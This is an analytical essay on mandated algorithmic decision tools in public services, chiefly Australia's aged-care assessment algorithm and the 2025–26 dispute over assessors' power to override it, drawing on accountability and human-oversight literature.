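# Mandated decision tools and brief staff training in public services: who controls the decision and who answers for it

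## Tools, frontline staff, and what it means to answer for a decision

Many governments require the staff who handle individual cases to use a decision tool. This is software or a scored form that turns facts about a person into a score, a risk category, a funding class or a recommended action. Probation officers, police, care assessors, social workers and benefit clerks all use such tools, often after brief training. The requirement, or mandate, may come from a law, a contract or a manager's instruction. Some mandates require staff only to run the tool, others to record its output, and others to follow that output. Usually a named person still signs the decision. Whether she controls the decision is a separate question from whether she should answer for it if it does harm.

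Thea Snow, of the British innovation foundation Nesta, invented a London social worker named Molly for Supporting Families' *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (2019), a post on a UK government blog. Molly takes calls from people worried about a child. A caller reports that a girl has had bruises on her arms and legs for three weeks. Molly enters the details, the tool returns a low risk rating, and she marks the case for no further action despite her misgivings. Suppose that her employer requires the tool, but her name still goes on the decision. If the girl comes to serious harm, somebody will ask why Molly did nothing. Whether the low rating seems an adequate answer will depend on facts about her job that the case file does not contain.

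### What the tool leaves to the worker

Much depends on what the agency lets the worker do with the rating. A tool may inform the decision, in which case the worker reads the score alongside everything else in the file and decides. It may recommend a decision, which stands unless the worker replaces it with a different one (an override), often with written reasons. Or it may determine the decision, in which case the worker supplies the answers and the output is the decision. Dutch probation officers can depart from the category their risk tool gives, while the tool that sets funding classes for older Australians comes close to determining the decision.

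*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how decisions at the Dutch student grants office passed from officers to a computer over about twenty years. Officers once knew many of their applicants, phoned them to ask how they were doing, and set each grant by their own view of the student's talent and need. The first computers arrived in the mid-1960s and did little more than store information and print the officer's decision. By the early 1980s, officers could only accept or reject the decision the computer proposed. In 1986, a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in detail. Staff then typed in the forms, the computer decided and printed the letter, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected.

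In the early 1980s, officers were still formally responsible for assessing applications and could say no, but according to Bovens and Zouridis, in practice they pressed a button. So an agency's description of its tool as "advisory" is weak evidence about who decides. If nobody has the time or standing to use an override, the worker has roughly as little control over the decision as the form-typists of 1986.

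Staff can also have more control over a decision than they appear to. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, note that in complicated areas of law staff can still steer a case through what they type in. A worker who cannot change the tool's output directly may therefore be able to change the answers that produce it. This control is covert and leaves no record that the worker disagreed.

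### Why agencies require tools

How the old student grants office worked is also a fair argument for automating it. Officials gave women smaller grants than men because they reasoned that women could sew their own clothes. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Two students in the same position could get different amounts without knowing why. Zouridis and colleagues credit automation in large benefit and tax agencies with much faster processing, far less paperwork and an end to this sort of personal prejudice.

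The same Dutch literature also describes a drawback of consistency. A driver who could show convincingly that a speed sign had been missing could once hope that the public prosecutor would reduce the fine. After the Netherlands moved traffic fines to an automated administrative system in 1990, the law no longer allowed such reductions.

Agencies also adopt these tools because they are short of staff and money. *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) describes US agencies that use them to stretch scarce resources and to correct for the limits of human judgement, including worker bias. The researchers interviewed 16 people at three agencies, most of them leaders or developers. Those who promoted the tools spoke of "convincing" frontline workers, and their explanations for the workers' doubts differed from the workers' own. The sample is small (the researchers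 approached 19 agencies), but the agencies that declined were probably no more candid than those that took part. Efficiency is also the main motive in Canada, where Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, examined all 409 systems in the federal government's first public AI register and found that departments use 86% of them internally, for efficiency. That count includes all kinds of AI systems, not only tools that affect a person's case.

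The argument from accuracy is the most serious. Actuarial models weigh a fixed set of facts by their past statistical link to an outcome, and Snow's post for Supporting Families cites many studies in which they predicted risk better than professionals did. The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a child-welfare risk model from Pennsylvania, accept that finding but also write that such tools "cannot and should not replace sound clinical judgment".

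These positions are compatible, because a model can be more accurate over ten thousand calls and still be wrong about one where the decisive fact is not among its inputs. In another of Snow's examples, the tool returns a low rating for a child who has missed a week of school. Molly rings the mother, hears what she takes for an acute psychosis, which no field on the form would have captured, and escalates the case.

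Another gap in the argument is that the studies compare a model alone with a professional alone, whereas a mandate usually produces a professional working with a model. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) report the objection that nobody has yet shown how to combine the two so that the joint decision is reliably better than either would make alone. They also cite examples of operators who did catch a system's errors, and call the record mixed. They add that critics find it ironic for an agency to buy a tool because its staff make mistakes and then appoint the same staff to catch the tool's mistakes.

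### Where discretion goes

Discretion is the freedom that rules leave a worker to choose between outcomes in a case. The standard account is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who meet the public and hand out benefits or sanctions. These workers never have enough time or money for their cases. They are trained to treat each person individually, but their caseloads make that impossible, so they cope by inventing routines. Lipsky argued that these routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". A legislature may promise help to everyone in need, but the help a family actually receives is determined by the clerk's routines.

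He thought the staff's habits were at best decent ways of processing people in bulk, and at worst favouritism and stereotyping. Even so, he thought society was not prepared to let machines make decisions about people.

If frontline workers make policy in this sense, then part of the responsibility for it is theirs. Bovens and Zouridis asked what happens to that share once software does the work, and concluded that discretion moves away from the caseworker. In a street-level bureaucracy, as they called it, the caseworker decides. In a screen-level bureaucracy she still handles the case, but fixed templates and decision trees leave her little choice. In a system-level bureaucracy no one handles ordinary cases, and discretion lies with the system designers, legal policy staff and IT specialists. They choose what counts as income, how to interpret vague words in the statute, and which databases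 to connect. The designers of the Dutch student finance system, for example, built in a reading of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected. Such an error affects everyone the rule covers, whereas a clerk's misreading affects only her own applicants.

This applies less to Molly than people who cite the article tend to assume, because its claim covers large agencies that apply if-then rules to thousands of similar cases. Zouridis and colleagues repeated in 2020 that they made no claim about police, social work, schools or courts, though they saw some of the same trends there. They also reported that later research had confirmed the original thesis only in part. Inspectors, for example, behaved strategically to protect their room for judgement, and a study of two Dutch cases found that discretion at the operational level had become hidden rather than moved. For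 a social worker or a probation officer, then, the decision is more likely to be split between her and whoever chose the questions and set the cut-off between "low" and "medium".

Ministers and senior managers still hold formal authority, because they must approve the changes that software engineers propose. But there may be no one in the chain who can still explain a given output. In two Dutch systems, for child benefit and income tax, Zouridis and colleagues found decision rules so entangled in old software that even the IT experts could not isolate them.

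### Accountability and responsibility

Accountability consists mostly of explaining. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it narrowly enough that an outsider can check it against the facts, whereas people often use the word for nearly everything good in government, including courtesy. In his definition, an actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a court, an ombudsman, a parliament or a professional tribunal. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be as informal as bad publicity and need not follow in every case, but if none are possible, Bovens considers the actor to be only providing information.

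By this standard, Canada's register does not yet provide accountability. It lists systems publicly, but it doesn't require anyone to answer for them before a forum. Das and colleagues add that its entries leave out human discretion and the training staff need to run the systems, which is information a forum would want.

A forum also has to decide which actor to hold to account, and in a large organisation many people contribute to any decision. Bovens writes that a forum can hold to account the organisation itself, the official at the top, any member on behalf of the rest, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. He considers the individual approach the most adequate morally. With a mandated tool it is also the easiest to get wrong, because some contributions are more visible than others. The file names Molly but not the person who set the cut-off. She can expect questions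 from her manager, and perhaps from a professional body or a court. In contrast, Bovens and Zouridis asked in 2002 to whom system designers were accountable at all, and according to the 2020 follow-up, political control of IT specialists in the Netherlands was still quite limited.

Being accountable is different from being responsible, which has several senses. Molly is causally responsible if closing the case contributed to the harm. She is morally responsible if it would be fair to blame her. She is legally responsible if some rule attaches liability or a penalty to what she did, and the tests for that differ between countries and areas of law. She is accountable if a forum can make her explain herself, whether or not she is responsible in any of these senses. People are often accountable without being responsible, or responsible in one sense but not another. A minister answers to parliament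 for a decision that she never saw. A clerk who typed a student's form into the 1986 system helped to cause the refusal it printed, but it would be odd to blame her for it.

Philosophers since Aristotle have mostly set two conditions for fair blame, control and knowledge. The person must have been able to affect the outcome, and must have understood enough about the situation to see what was at stake. Ignorance excuses people only up to a point, since they can be at fault for not finding out. But if the agency chose what Molly would learn about the tool, it bears much of the fault for what she did not know.

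Control and knowledge may also be harder to separate than the textbook distinction suggests. In an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt less knowledgeable, than participants who had one. Perhaps people who cannot change a result understand less of what is happening, or perhaps they only say so afterwards. The findings are self-reported feelings in a task very different from casework, so I would treat them only as a hint.

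### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues build on the ideas of control and knowledge, and take the purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions.

She needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She lacks it if the stop button does not work or if her workplace ignores her interventions by default. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options, and distinguish them from options that are real but unattractive. She needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough, though not everything, about what the system is doing, how it might be wrong, what she can do about it and what would follow. She needs self-control, the ability to settle on a course of action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a numbingly dull job can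 take away. She also needs fitting intentions, which means she has to want to reduce the risk.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so effectiveness consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An agency that mandates a tool and takes away a worker's power to change its output therefore weakens both its safeguard and its grounds for blaming her. Unless she could have changed the result, the agency cannot consistently tell the public that she is a check on the tool and then blame her when the check fails.

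The four conditions are a philosophical proposal, not a finding, and each can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading their idea of responsibility as a legal one, and legal tests of human involvement have their own wording. Their overseer also differs slightly from a caseworker, who uses the tool for her own cases while she is supposed to be watching it for errors. They list that double role among the things that can undermine a person's intentions. Still, the conditions apply well to casework, where effective control means having the authority, knowledge, time and willingness to notice a wrong output and change the result.

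The training column in the table below follows Sterz and colleagues, who hold that training could in principle help with every condition. The mandate column applies their reasoning to the rules frontline staff work under.

| Condition | What a mandate affects | What training affects |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Directly: whether staff may change the output, how quickly they must do it, and whose approval they need | Only at the margin: staff can learn to use the options they have |
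| Epistemic access | Indirectly: whether staff see the output before forming their own view, and how long they have for a case | Directly: how the tool works, where it fails, and practice in spotting wrong outputs |
| Self-control | Indirectly, through workload and the design of the job | In part: staff can learn to notice when their attention slips |
| Fitting intentions | Directly: what staff must justify, and which goals compete with checking the tool | In part: staff can learn that the job includes disagreeing with the tool |

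The top row deserves the most attention. A trainer can show Molly where the override button is, but only the agency can give her one. The effect of a duty to give reasons, in the bottom row, is less predictable. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who feel accountable may pay closer attention, but also that a worker who must file a report after each override, and doubts she could defend the override, may let an output stand when she ought to change it.

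## How a mandate narrows what staff can decide

A mandate can leave a worker nearly free or give her no choice, depending mostly on what happens when she disagrees with the tool. The loosest mandate only requires staff to complete the tool. Molly must enter the details of every call and obtain a rating, but she may then decide as she thinks best and doesn't have to defend a decision that differs from the rating. The requirement still affects her work, because the form takes minutes away from the call and she sees a rating before making up her mind.

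The duty constrains staff a little more when the software automatically copies its output into the case file. Molly can still decide against the rating, but she can't keep it out of the record. If the tool rates a call as low risk and she sends someone who finds nothing wrong, the file shows a wasted visit that she could have avoided by following the rating. If she closes the case instead and the child comes to harm, the file shows that her decision matched the rating. The record therefore protects her better when she agrees with the tool, whether or not that is best for the child.

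A stricter form of mandate requires written reasons, but only from staff who depart from the tool's output. If accepting the output takes one click and departing from it takes ten minutes of writing, a worker who departs in five cases a day loses most of an hour. Written reasons give a manager or a court something to examine, and having to write them discourages staff from overriding the tool on a whim. But a worker who accepts a low rating for a child with three weeks of bruises doesn't have to explain why, so the record can't show whether she thought about it.

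An agency can also require a supervisor to approve a departure from the tool's recommendation before it takes effect, as Allegheny County does when staff want to screen out its highest-scoring calls. The worker can then only recommend the departure, and the decision is made by a supervisor who has probably never spoken to the family.

Other agencies let staff change a tool's output in one direction only. Spanish police, for instance, may raise the risk level that their domestic-violence tool gives but not lower it. Such a rule makes sense where the agency fears a missed danger far more than a wasted patrol, but it stops staff from correcting any overestimates they notice. When the output is a sum of public money, an upward-only rule also means that every correction increases spending.

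At the far end there is no override. The worker supplies the answers and may sign the result, but she cannot replace it.

This order is only approximate. A supervisor who signs everything may constrain staff less than a reasons form that takes half an hour to fill in. An agency can also combine several of these rules, and one tool can bind staff more tightly on some decisions than on others. In Australian aged care, assessors can override the tool when recommending some services but not others.

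### From an interview to a funding level

Australia's Support at Home program pays for help at home for older people who might otherwise need a nursing home. It started on 1 November 2025, the same day as a new Aged Care Act. An estimated 1.1 million people get aged care through the home support system, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The tool includes 11 clinically validated instruments that the assessor can use, such as a mobility index, a depression scale and cognitive tests. An algorithm then uses the entries to assign the person to a class. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, which runs the system, described these steps in briefing papers that it later released under the Freedom of Information Act.

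The algorithm starts with what a person can and cannot do, then accounts for how well her current help meets her needs. Two women may both struggle to shower and cook, but if one lives alone and the other lives with a daughter who cooks, the second has fewer unmet needs. Finally, the algorithm adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one person's situation more complex than that of others with the same abilities and help. Failing memory might be one for the woman who lives alone.

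The algorithm finds the person ineligible for ongoing home support, assigns them a class in the separate Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or places them in one of eight Support at Home levels. The levels run from A$10,731 a year to A$78,106, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, and a result one level too low can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. A second algorithm sets a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money.

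The Aged Care Rules 2025, which are delegated legislation under the Act, set out the first two steps but not the third, so an assessor could not have worked out a client's level from the Rules alone. The third step consists of regression equations, which are formulas that weight several facts using numbers fitted to data. In an internal email of October 2025, an official argued that outside experts could still examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". That may be right, since a regression equation is easy to check once someone publishes it.

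### The change of 31 October 2025

Assessors had heard beforehand that they could apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's outputs, according to HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site. The site also reported that Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the IAT, regards the final tool as a betrayal of the group's intention that it take in assessors' notes and adjustments.

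The department's emails suggest that officials were still settling the matter less than two weeks before the new rules were due to take effect. On 14 October the head of the branch responsible for assessments sent a colleague some "dot points on override", and on 19 October officials were commenting on a list of example scenarios.

Version 8.1 of the assessment manual came out on Friday 31 October. It allowed assessors to override the IAT when they recommended certain short-term services, such as restorative care, end-of-life care and care after a hospital stay. It also allowed an override in favour of residential care. Assessors who recommended ongoing home support had to accept the level that the system generated and could not change it, for example from level 3 to level 4.

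The department presented this as a clarification in its notice to staff, but the questions and answers officials prepared for the same day were blunter. One expected question began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The prepared answer was that the algorithm was based on more than 22,000 assessments, that assessors still used their judgement when completing the tool, and that the department would monitor the results. None of this explains what an assessor should do when a client's level looks wrong.

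They also prepared to tell anyone who asked that assessors could not override the result for First Nations people, but should consider using the culturally appropriate instruments in the IAT. In the trial of the tool, assessors had made very little use of either the cognitive test designed for Aboriginal people or the general one until the department sent reminders partway through.

The staff briefings followed the same timetable. Under the department's plan, assessors could be applying the new limit before their managers had been to a meeting about it. Officials planned to telephone every assessment organisation on the Friday, the day before the new Act and the new program started. Operational managers were to have a "brief meeting" in the week of Monday 3 November and pass the news to their own teams. A message to a network of lead educators was to follow that meeting.

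The software apparently still let an assessor override a home support level. It prompted her for a reason when she did, but not when she accepted the result. The department planned to monitor these overrides from 1 November and to raise with the assessor's employer any that broke the guidance, as part of contract management. The national audit office's page *Aged care single assessment system* puts the contracts at A$1.5 billion over five years. The department promised a "supportive and educational approach" while people adjusted, and perhaps it kept to that. But an employer that depends on the department as its only customer for this work is unlikely to treat the department's guidance as optional.

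So in the first weeks the ban consisted of a manual, a reason box and the knowledge that somebody was counting.

### Who decides under section 78

After the assessment, an official called an assessment delegate formally makes the decisions, approving access to services under section 65 of the Act and setting the classification level under section 78. Section 78 decisions must follow the criteria, methods or procedures that the Rules prescribe. The department relied on section 81-10 of the Rules, which defines the criteria for each level. Its officials reasoned that because these criteria are prescriptive, a delegate has no power to approve a level other than the one the IAT produces.

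The assessors' user guide bars overrides and cites section 81-10. Paul Scarr, an opposition senator, attacked this reading on 11 March 2026, pointing out that the section does not mention overrides (Scarr 2026, *Senate Speech*). He sat on the committee that examined the Rules, and he said nobody had suggested to the committee that guidelines would prevent assessors from overruling an assessment.

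Both sides may be correct. If a rule attaches each level to fixed criteria and gives nobody the power to depart from them, staff cannot override the result, even though no sentence forbids it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later agreed with the department that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. Scarr's complaint about scrutiny still holds, because a committee that checks a draft for bans will not notice that a power is missing. A legislature can therefore remove staff discretion without discussing it.

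The assessor chooses the answers, the delegate signs the decision, the Rules fix most of the method, and the people who fitted the equations settled the rest. If a family asks the delegate why their mother got level 3, she can tell them which answers the assessor chose, but she can justify the level only by saying that the law required it.

She also could do little if she disagreed. The department's questions and answers cover what happens when the client, the assessor or the delegate does not accept the outcome, but the only remedy they give is for the client, who may ask the department for a review within 28 days. A delegate could request a correction within 42 days of the decision if she found an actual error, but not just because she thought the level was too low.

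Staff could still choose how to answer the tool's questions. An assessor who feared that her client would get too little could describe a borderline need as severe. Zouridis and colleagues observed something similar, with staff steering cases through what they type in. There is no public evidence of how often this happens. If it does happen, it undermines the consistency that the ban was meant to secure and leaves answers in the file that the assessor does not quite believe.

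### What the trial assessments support

The department has defended the algorithm many times by citing the trial assessments from a three-month pilot that began in April 2023. Assessors completed the IAT for 22,002 older people, and the department then hired Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, to review the data.

Taylor Fry's brief was to judge whether the data were fit for purpose, meaning complete, valid, reliable and free of bias. The reviewers did not analyse the model the department was building from the data. They thought the data would be a rich source for funding and policy work if the department could develop a robust model.

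The reviewers' opinion mainly concerned a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 and would not set funding directly. They thought it prudent to run any such system for a period without letting it affect anyone's funding. They said it was important to their review that a human might still make the final funding decision, and they did not consider whether the system would perform well enough without one, which was outside the review's scope. They urged the department to validate the data further and not to rely solely on their opinions.

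The review neither endorses nor condemns what happened in November 2025. The reviewers expected substantial testing to come first and the results to settle how much final responsibility a human should keep.

The sample is also much smaller for some parts of the IAT than its total size suggests. Many of the tool's instruments open only when a person meets set criteria. Fewer than 3% of participants, or at most about 660 people, completed the depression scale, and the same was true of each of the two incontinence scales. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people met the criteria, in which case the low numbers don't indicate a mistake. But a model fitted to these data still has much less information about people with unusual problems, who are probably the people whose results an assessor would most want to change.

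Later evidence further complicates the department's claim. According to Aged Care Guide, it emerged at a Senate hearing that the algorithm had never been trialled before the rollout. This is compatible with the 22,002 assessments, because the pilot tested the questions and collected answers, which is different from testing a formula that decides what people get. The department also told the Ombudsman that it had used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to revise the classification algorithm. Those assessments can show which kinds of client are common and how the levels would be spread across them, but not, by themselves, whether level 3 was enough for the people who would have received it.

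The Hindustan Times article describes the evidence needed. Researchers would assess a large number of people, record the care they received, and check whether it produced good results for people with different levels of need. According to the article, there is no public evidence that anyone has done this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with a given set of answers would need. If so, professional judgement entered the system at the design stage, through experts who never met the client.

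The same article argues that each of the 11 instruments has an error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines the instruments. They may, but combining imperfect measures can also reduce error, as averaging does. The effect depends on how the equations weight the instruments, which outsiders could not check when the article appeared.

### The argument from consistency

The government's reason for the ban is that people with similar characteristics and needs should receive the same funding. The department also described aged-care money as limited and standardisation as a way to share it consistently and equitably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

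There are good reasons to limit assessors' discretion. Assessors differ in how generous they are, and families differ in how hard they push. If assessors may raise a level whenever they think it too low, a man with an articulate daughter may get level 5 while his neighbour with the same needs stays on level 4. The neighbour will probably never find out. If the budget is fixed, the extra money comes from someone still in the queue. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The Dutch student grants officers' private views about sewing and cars show what can influence decisions without such a limit.

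The critics answer that a consistent tool can make the same mistake every time. If the form does not capture how fast a disease progresses, everyone with that disease gets the same inadequate level of support. The Australian Greens claimed in *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) that the algorithm consistently under-assesses need and leaves people with motor neurone disease, a fatal condition that destroys muscle control, without even minimal support. The government had already made an exception for people with that disease before the Senate voted that day. "Either the IAT works, or it doesn't," Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, said in Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. She took the exception as proof that the tool had failed.

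Ruston's version is too simple, because a tool can classify most people well and a few very badly. But the exception shows that an assessor with an override could have helped these clients on the day of the interview. Because assessors had no override, the clients had to wait for the government to recognise a pattern and change the rules for everyone in their position. A person with a rare combination of problems may never fit a pattern that anyone recognises.

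The number of people the tool assesses wrongly is unknown, and the available figures are a poor guide. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results. About 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment by the time the Hindustan Times article appeared. That is less than half of one per cent of the 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, but few people appeal against anything, particularly if they are old and ill and don't know how the tool reached its answer.

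The outcomes of those reviews suggest the opposite. According to the Aged Care Guide's figures, reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, or 59% of those they ruled on. Another 215 requests were withdrawn, and 102 had no legal standing. But people ask for a review because something looks wrong, so their cases are not typical. A changed result also doesn't always mean that the algorithm failed. If the Rules bind the reviewer as they bind the delegate, many of the changes presumably came from corrected answers.

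The consistency argument is also incomplete because the algorithm can treat people alike only when assessors describe them alike. Two assessors may answer the same question about the same man differently. The ban on overrides removes variation that a delegate could see and count, but leaves the variation in assessors' answers, which is much harder to detect.

The department could also have measured the problem before banning overrides. It could monitor every override, so it could have allowed them for a year and checked whether some assessors raised levels far more often than others for similar clients. Such a difference would have been good evidence for a stricter rule. Consistency is at least as good a reason to monitor overrides closely as it is to ban them.

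### The Senate vote and the rival proposals

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill, jointly sponsored by the Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock, to restore the override. Only the governing Labor party voted against it. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reported that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised a new mechanism that same morning. It would let delegates refer a case to the System Governor, the head of the department. Rae expected that only a few people, those whose circumstances fit the tool badly, would need it.

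The government had already made a smaller change, which let delegates send a completed assessment back to the assessor if they found errors in it. With the Ombudsman's recommendation of October 2026, this made four ways to correct a wrong level. They differ mainly in who would have the power and on what grounds they could use it.

| Measure | Who can change the result | On what grounds | Account |
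|---|---|---|---|
| Return of the assessment | The assessor, by correcting the answers | The delegate finds errors | Egan |
| Escalation | The System Governor, when a delegate refers a case | The tool does not capture the person's needs | Egan |
| Senate bill | The assessor | The tool has put need or priority too low | Aged Care Insite |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | The delegate | The result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests | EconoTimes |

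Returning an assessment helps when somebody has ticked the wrong box, but not when a client's level is too low even though all the answers are accurate, because the same answers will produce the same level again. Returning the assessment may also tempt an assessor to find an error where there is only a disagreement.

Under escalation, the delegate could act on a disagreement, but only by persuading someone in Canberra who has not met the client. On the scale of mandates, this resembles supervisor approval, except that the supervisor is much higher in the hierarchy. The plan fits the minister's view that few cases are difficult. Groups in the sector disagreed and wanted professional judgement to be available in every assessment. Craig Gear, who heads the Older Persons Advocacy Network, called escalation "a step in the right direction" but wanted to know how appeals would work and how advocates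 would take part.

The Senate bill would do the most for assessors. According to Aged Care Insite, it would let them override a result that understates someone's needs, so they could only revise results upward. The bill would also require more informative decision notices and allow backdated reassessment for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025.

An upward-only override weakens the bill's answer to the consistency argument, because it builds in the drift towards higher spending that the government feared. Rae put the cost at "$6 to $11 billion" and also claimed that the bill would extend waiting times. Egan called these claims unsubstantiated, and the report of them does not give the period the cost covers. HeadTopics puts the number of people on ongoing packages in mid-2026 at more than 390,000. If Rae meant an annual cost, he was assuming an extra A$15,000 to A$28,000 per person, which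 is hard to believe when moving up a level is worth between A$5,300 and A$20,000. If he meant the cost over four years, the usual period for costing a measure in Australian budgets, the figure falls to between A$3,800 and A$7,000 per person a year. That would still require assessors to move a large share of all clients up a level.

Money may also not have been the tightest constraint. Rebekha Sharkie, a crossbench member of parliament, said that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the previous financial year. Rae attributed the underspending to providers, who had been slower to meet demand than he expected. If he is right, the cost of raising one person's level would not necessarily have delayed help for another, though the extra demand on scarce care workers might have.

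The bill still had to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. In an interim report that HeadTopics described late in 2026, a Senate committee was still urging an immediate change in the law to permit overrides, so the bill had evidently not become law by then.

### What the Ombudsman found

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, had announced his investigation in April. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the commissioners for human rights and age discrimination welcomed it and called human oversight, transparency and review essential. Anderson published his report on 26 October 2026. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, the 104-page report concludes that the department administered the system unreasonably.

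Much of his criticism concerns explanation. He found that no public account adequately described how an assessor's answers became a result, and said that until one did, the IAT was a "technological black box". The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, eleven months after the start. He welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. He also found that the department had failed to comply with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that had wrongly billed welfare recipients. One was to provide plain-language explanations, a route to review and public access to business rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions.

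Anderson was equally critical of the legal work behind the ban. According to Orange City Life, he said that officials had not understood "key components of the legal framework" and perhaps still did not. A year earlier, officials had prepared to assure assessment organisations that the change rested on "clear legal guidance". Anderson accepted that the law gave staff no authority to override, but he argued that the department had not understood the law it had made or what it was supposed to be making.

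He also said that the department's testing and consultation had concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, although its public statements gave the impression that they had concerned the present tool. UA.News adds that he found no meaningful consultation on the current model.

His investigation did not test the algorithm. EconoTimes reports that he neither checked whether the clinical results were correct nor established how often they were wrong. According to Orange City Life, he described many of the outcomes as inappropriate, but that statement can only rest on complaints and individual cases. SocialMag, a French site, recounts one in which the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease complained that the system had given her a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs. This troubling case does not show how many others are like it,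 but it suggests that the priority algorithm needs as much attention as the funding levels, which have dominated the public argument.

His findings about the workforce bear directly on the override but have had less attention. The department had not made sure that assessment organisations met the quality controls in their contracts, and it had not verified that all assessors held the clinical qualifications their role required. This weakens the department's defence that assessors still exercised clinical judgement when they completed the tool. It also makes the critics' remedy less safe than it sounds, because an override would rely on the judgement of some assessors whose qualifications had not been verified.

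Anderson made ten recommendations. The central one would let delegates substitute their own decision for the algorithm's, on the grounds listed in the table. The department "noted" this recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to its narrower escalation route for complex cases. Anderson welcomed the new review pathway, which the government had announced in more detail on 16 October, but doubted it would be enough.

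The government expects that route to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms and expects to publish the results in the first half of that year. Until the route opens, a delegate who believes the algorithm has placed someone too low can send the assessment back if she finds an error. If she finds none, she has to sign, and her client has 28 days to ask for a review.

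## What brief training covers and leaves out

A brief meeting was perhaps enough to explain Australia's ban on overriding funding levels. Most mandates leave staff more room to disagree, and whether they can use that room depends partly on their training.

### Four things a course can teach

The most basic subject of brief training is how to operate the tool. Molly, the invented social worker, has to know which screen to open, what each question means and where to enter the rating. The questions can be hard to interpret. For example, two social workers may need an afternoon of worked examples before they agree on what the form counts as a "serious" injury.

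She also needs to know what the output means. A "low" rating might mean that few such children come to harm, or only that this child ranks below most other reported children. The rating also refers to a particular outcome over a particular period, which may not match the harm she has in mind.

Knowing what a rating means is different from knowing when the tool is unreliable. The latter requires knowing which kinds of cases the developers had little data on, which facts the form doesn't record, and which errors people have already found. Molly could understand exactly what "low" means and still trust the rating for a newborn, even though the developers had hardly any newborns in their data.

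The procedure for departing from the tool's output takes a few minutes to teach: which button to press, whose approval to get, and what to write. The grounds for departing are harder to teach, because the agency has to decide what counts as a good reason, and many good reasons depend on knowing where the tool fails. A worker who has learned only the procedure may disagree with the tool but has little basis for overriding it beyond her own unease.

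The few well-documented short courses only partly fit the expectation that brief training will cover how to use a tool and what its output means but skip the rest. That expectation arises because a supplier can teach staff to use the software, but teaching them when to doubt it requires someone to have tested it on the agency's own cases.

### A police trial in the West Midlands

From October 2021 until about May 2022, West Midlands Police in England required offender managers in two units to use a new dashboard. Offender managers are officers who supervise people who have committed crimes and try to keep them from committing more. The dashboard showed a harm score for the seriousness of a person's current offending and a machine-learning prediction of whether it would become more serious. Babuta (2022) evaluated the trial in *Independent Report on the West Midlands Police RFSDi Harm Score*,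 using interviews and focus groups with 15 people and a survey that drew 11 replies.

Everyone in the trial attended a session on the dashboard's purpose and function before having to use it. The force held nine sessions, three of them online. One sergeant described the training as "an hour over Skype" and was as confused afterward as before. Most of the survey respondents thought they had received too little training and written guidance.

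Most people in the study did not clearly recognise the difference between the score and the prediction. The sessions had therefore not taught them what the outputs meant, which even a short course should do. The difference matters in daily work because an officer can check a harm score against the person's record, but a 90% chance of escalation is a forecast that can be wrong even if every fact behind it is right.

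Officers worked out some of the tool's weak points for themselves. They noticed that it included only people the police had charged, so a suspect with a string of arrests but no charge did not appear. Nor did a prolific burglar who had just moved in from another force's area. They also found high scores for people in prison. Babuta cautions that nobody could confirm whether the people officers thought the tool had missed were really high risk.

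None of the nine constables and sergeants who answered the survey found the score useful or used it regularly, even though the force required them to. Poor training therefore did not make these officers rely on the tool too much. The two inspectors who answered liked it. They had been closer to its development and had probably learned there what the sessions failed to convey. But there were too few replies to separate the effects of training, rank and bad software. One constable had waited up to five minutes for the dashboard to load a single person's details.

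### A course still to be designed

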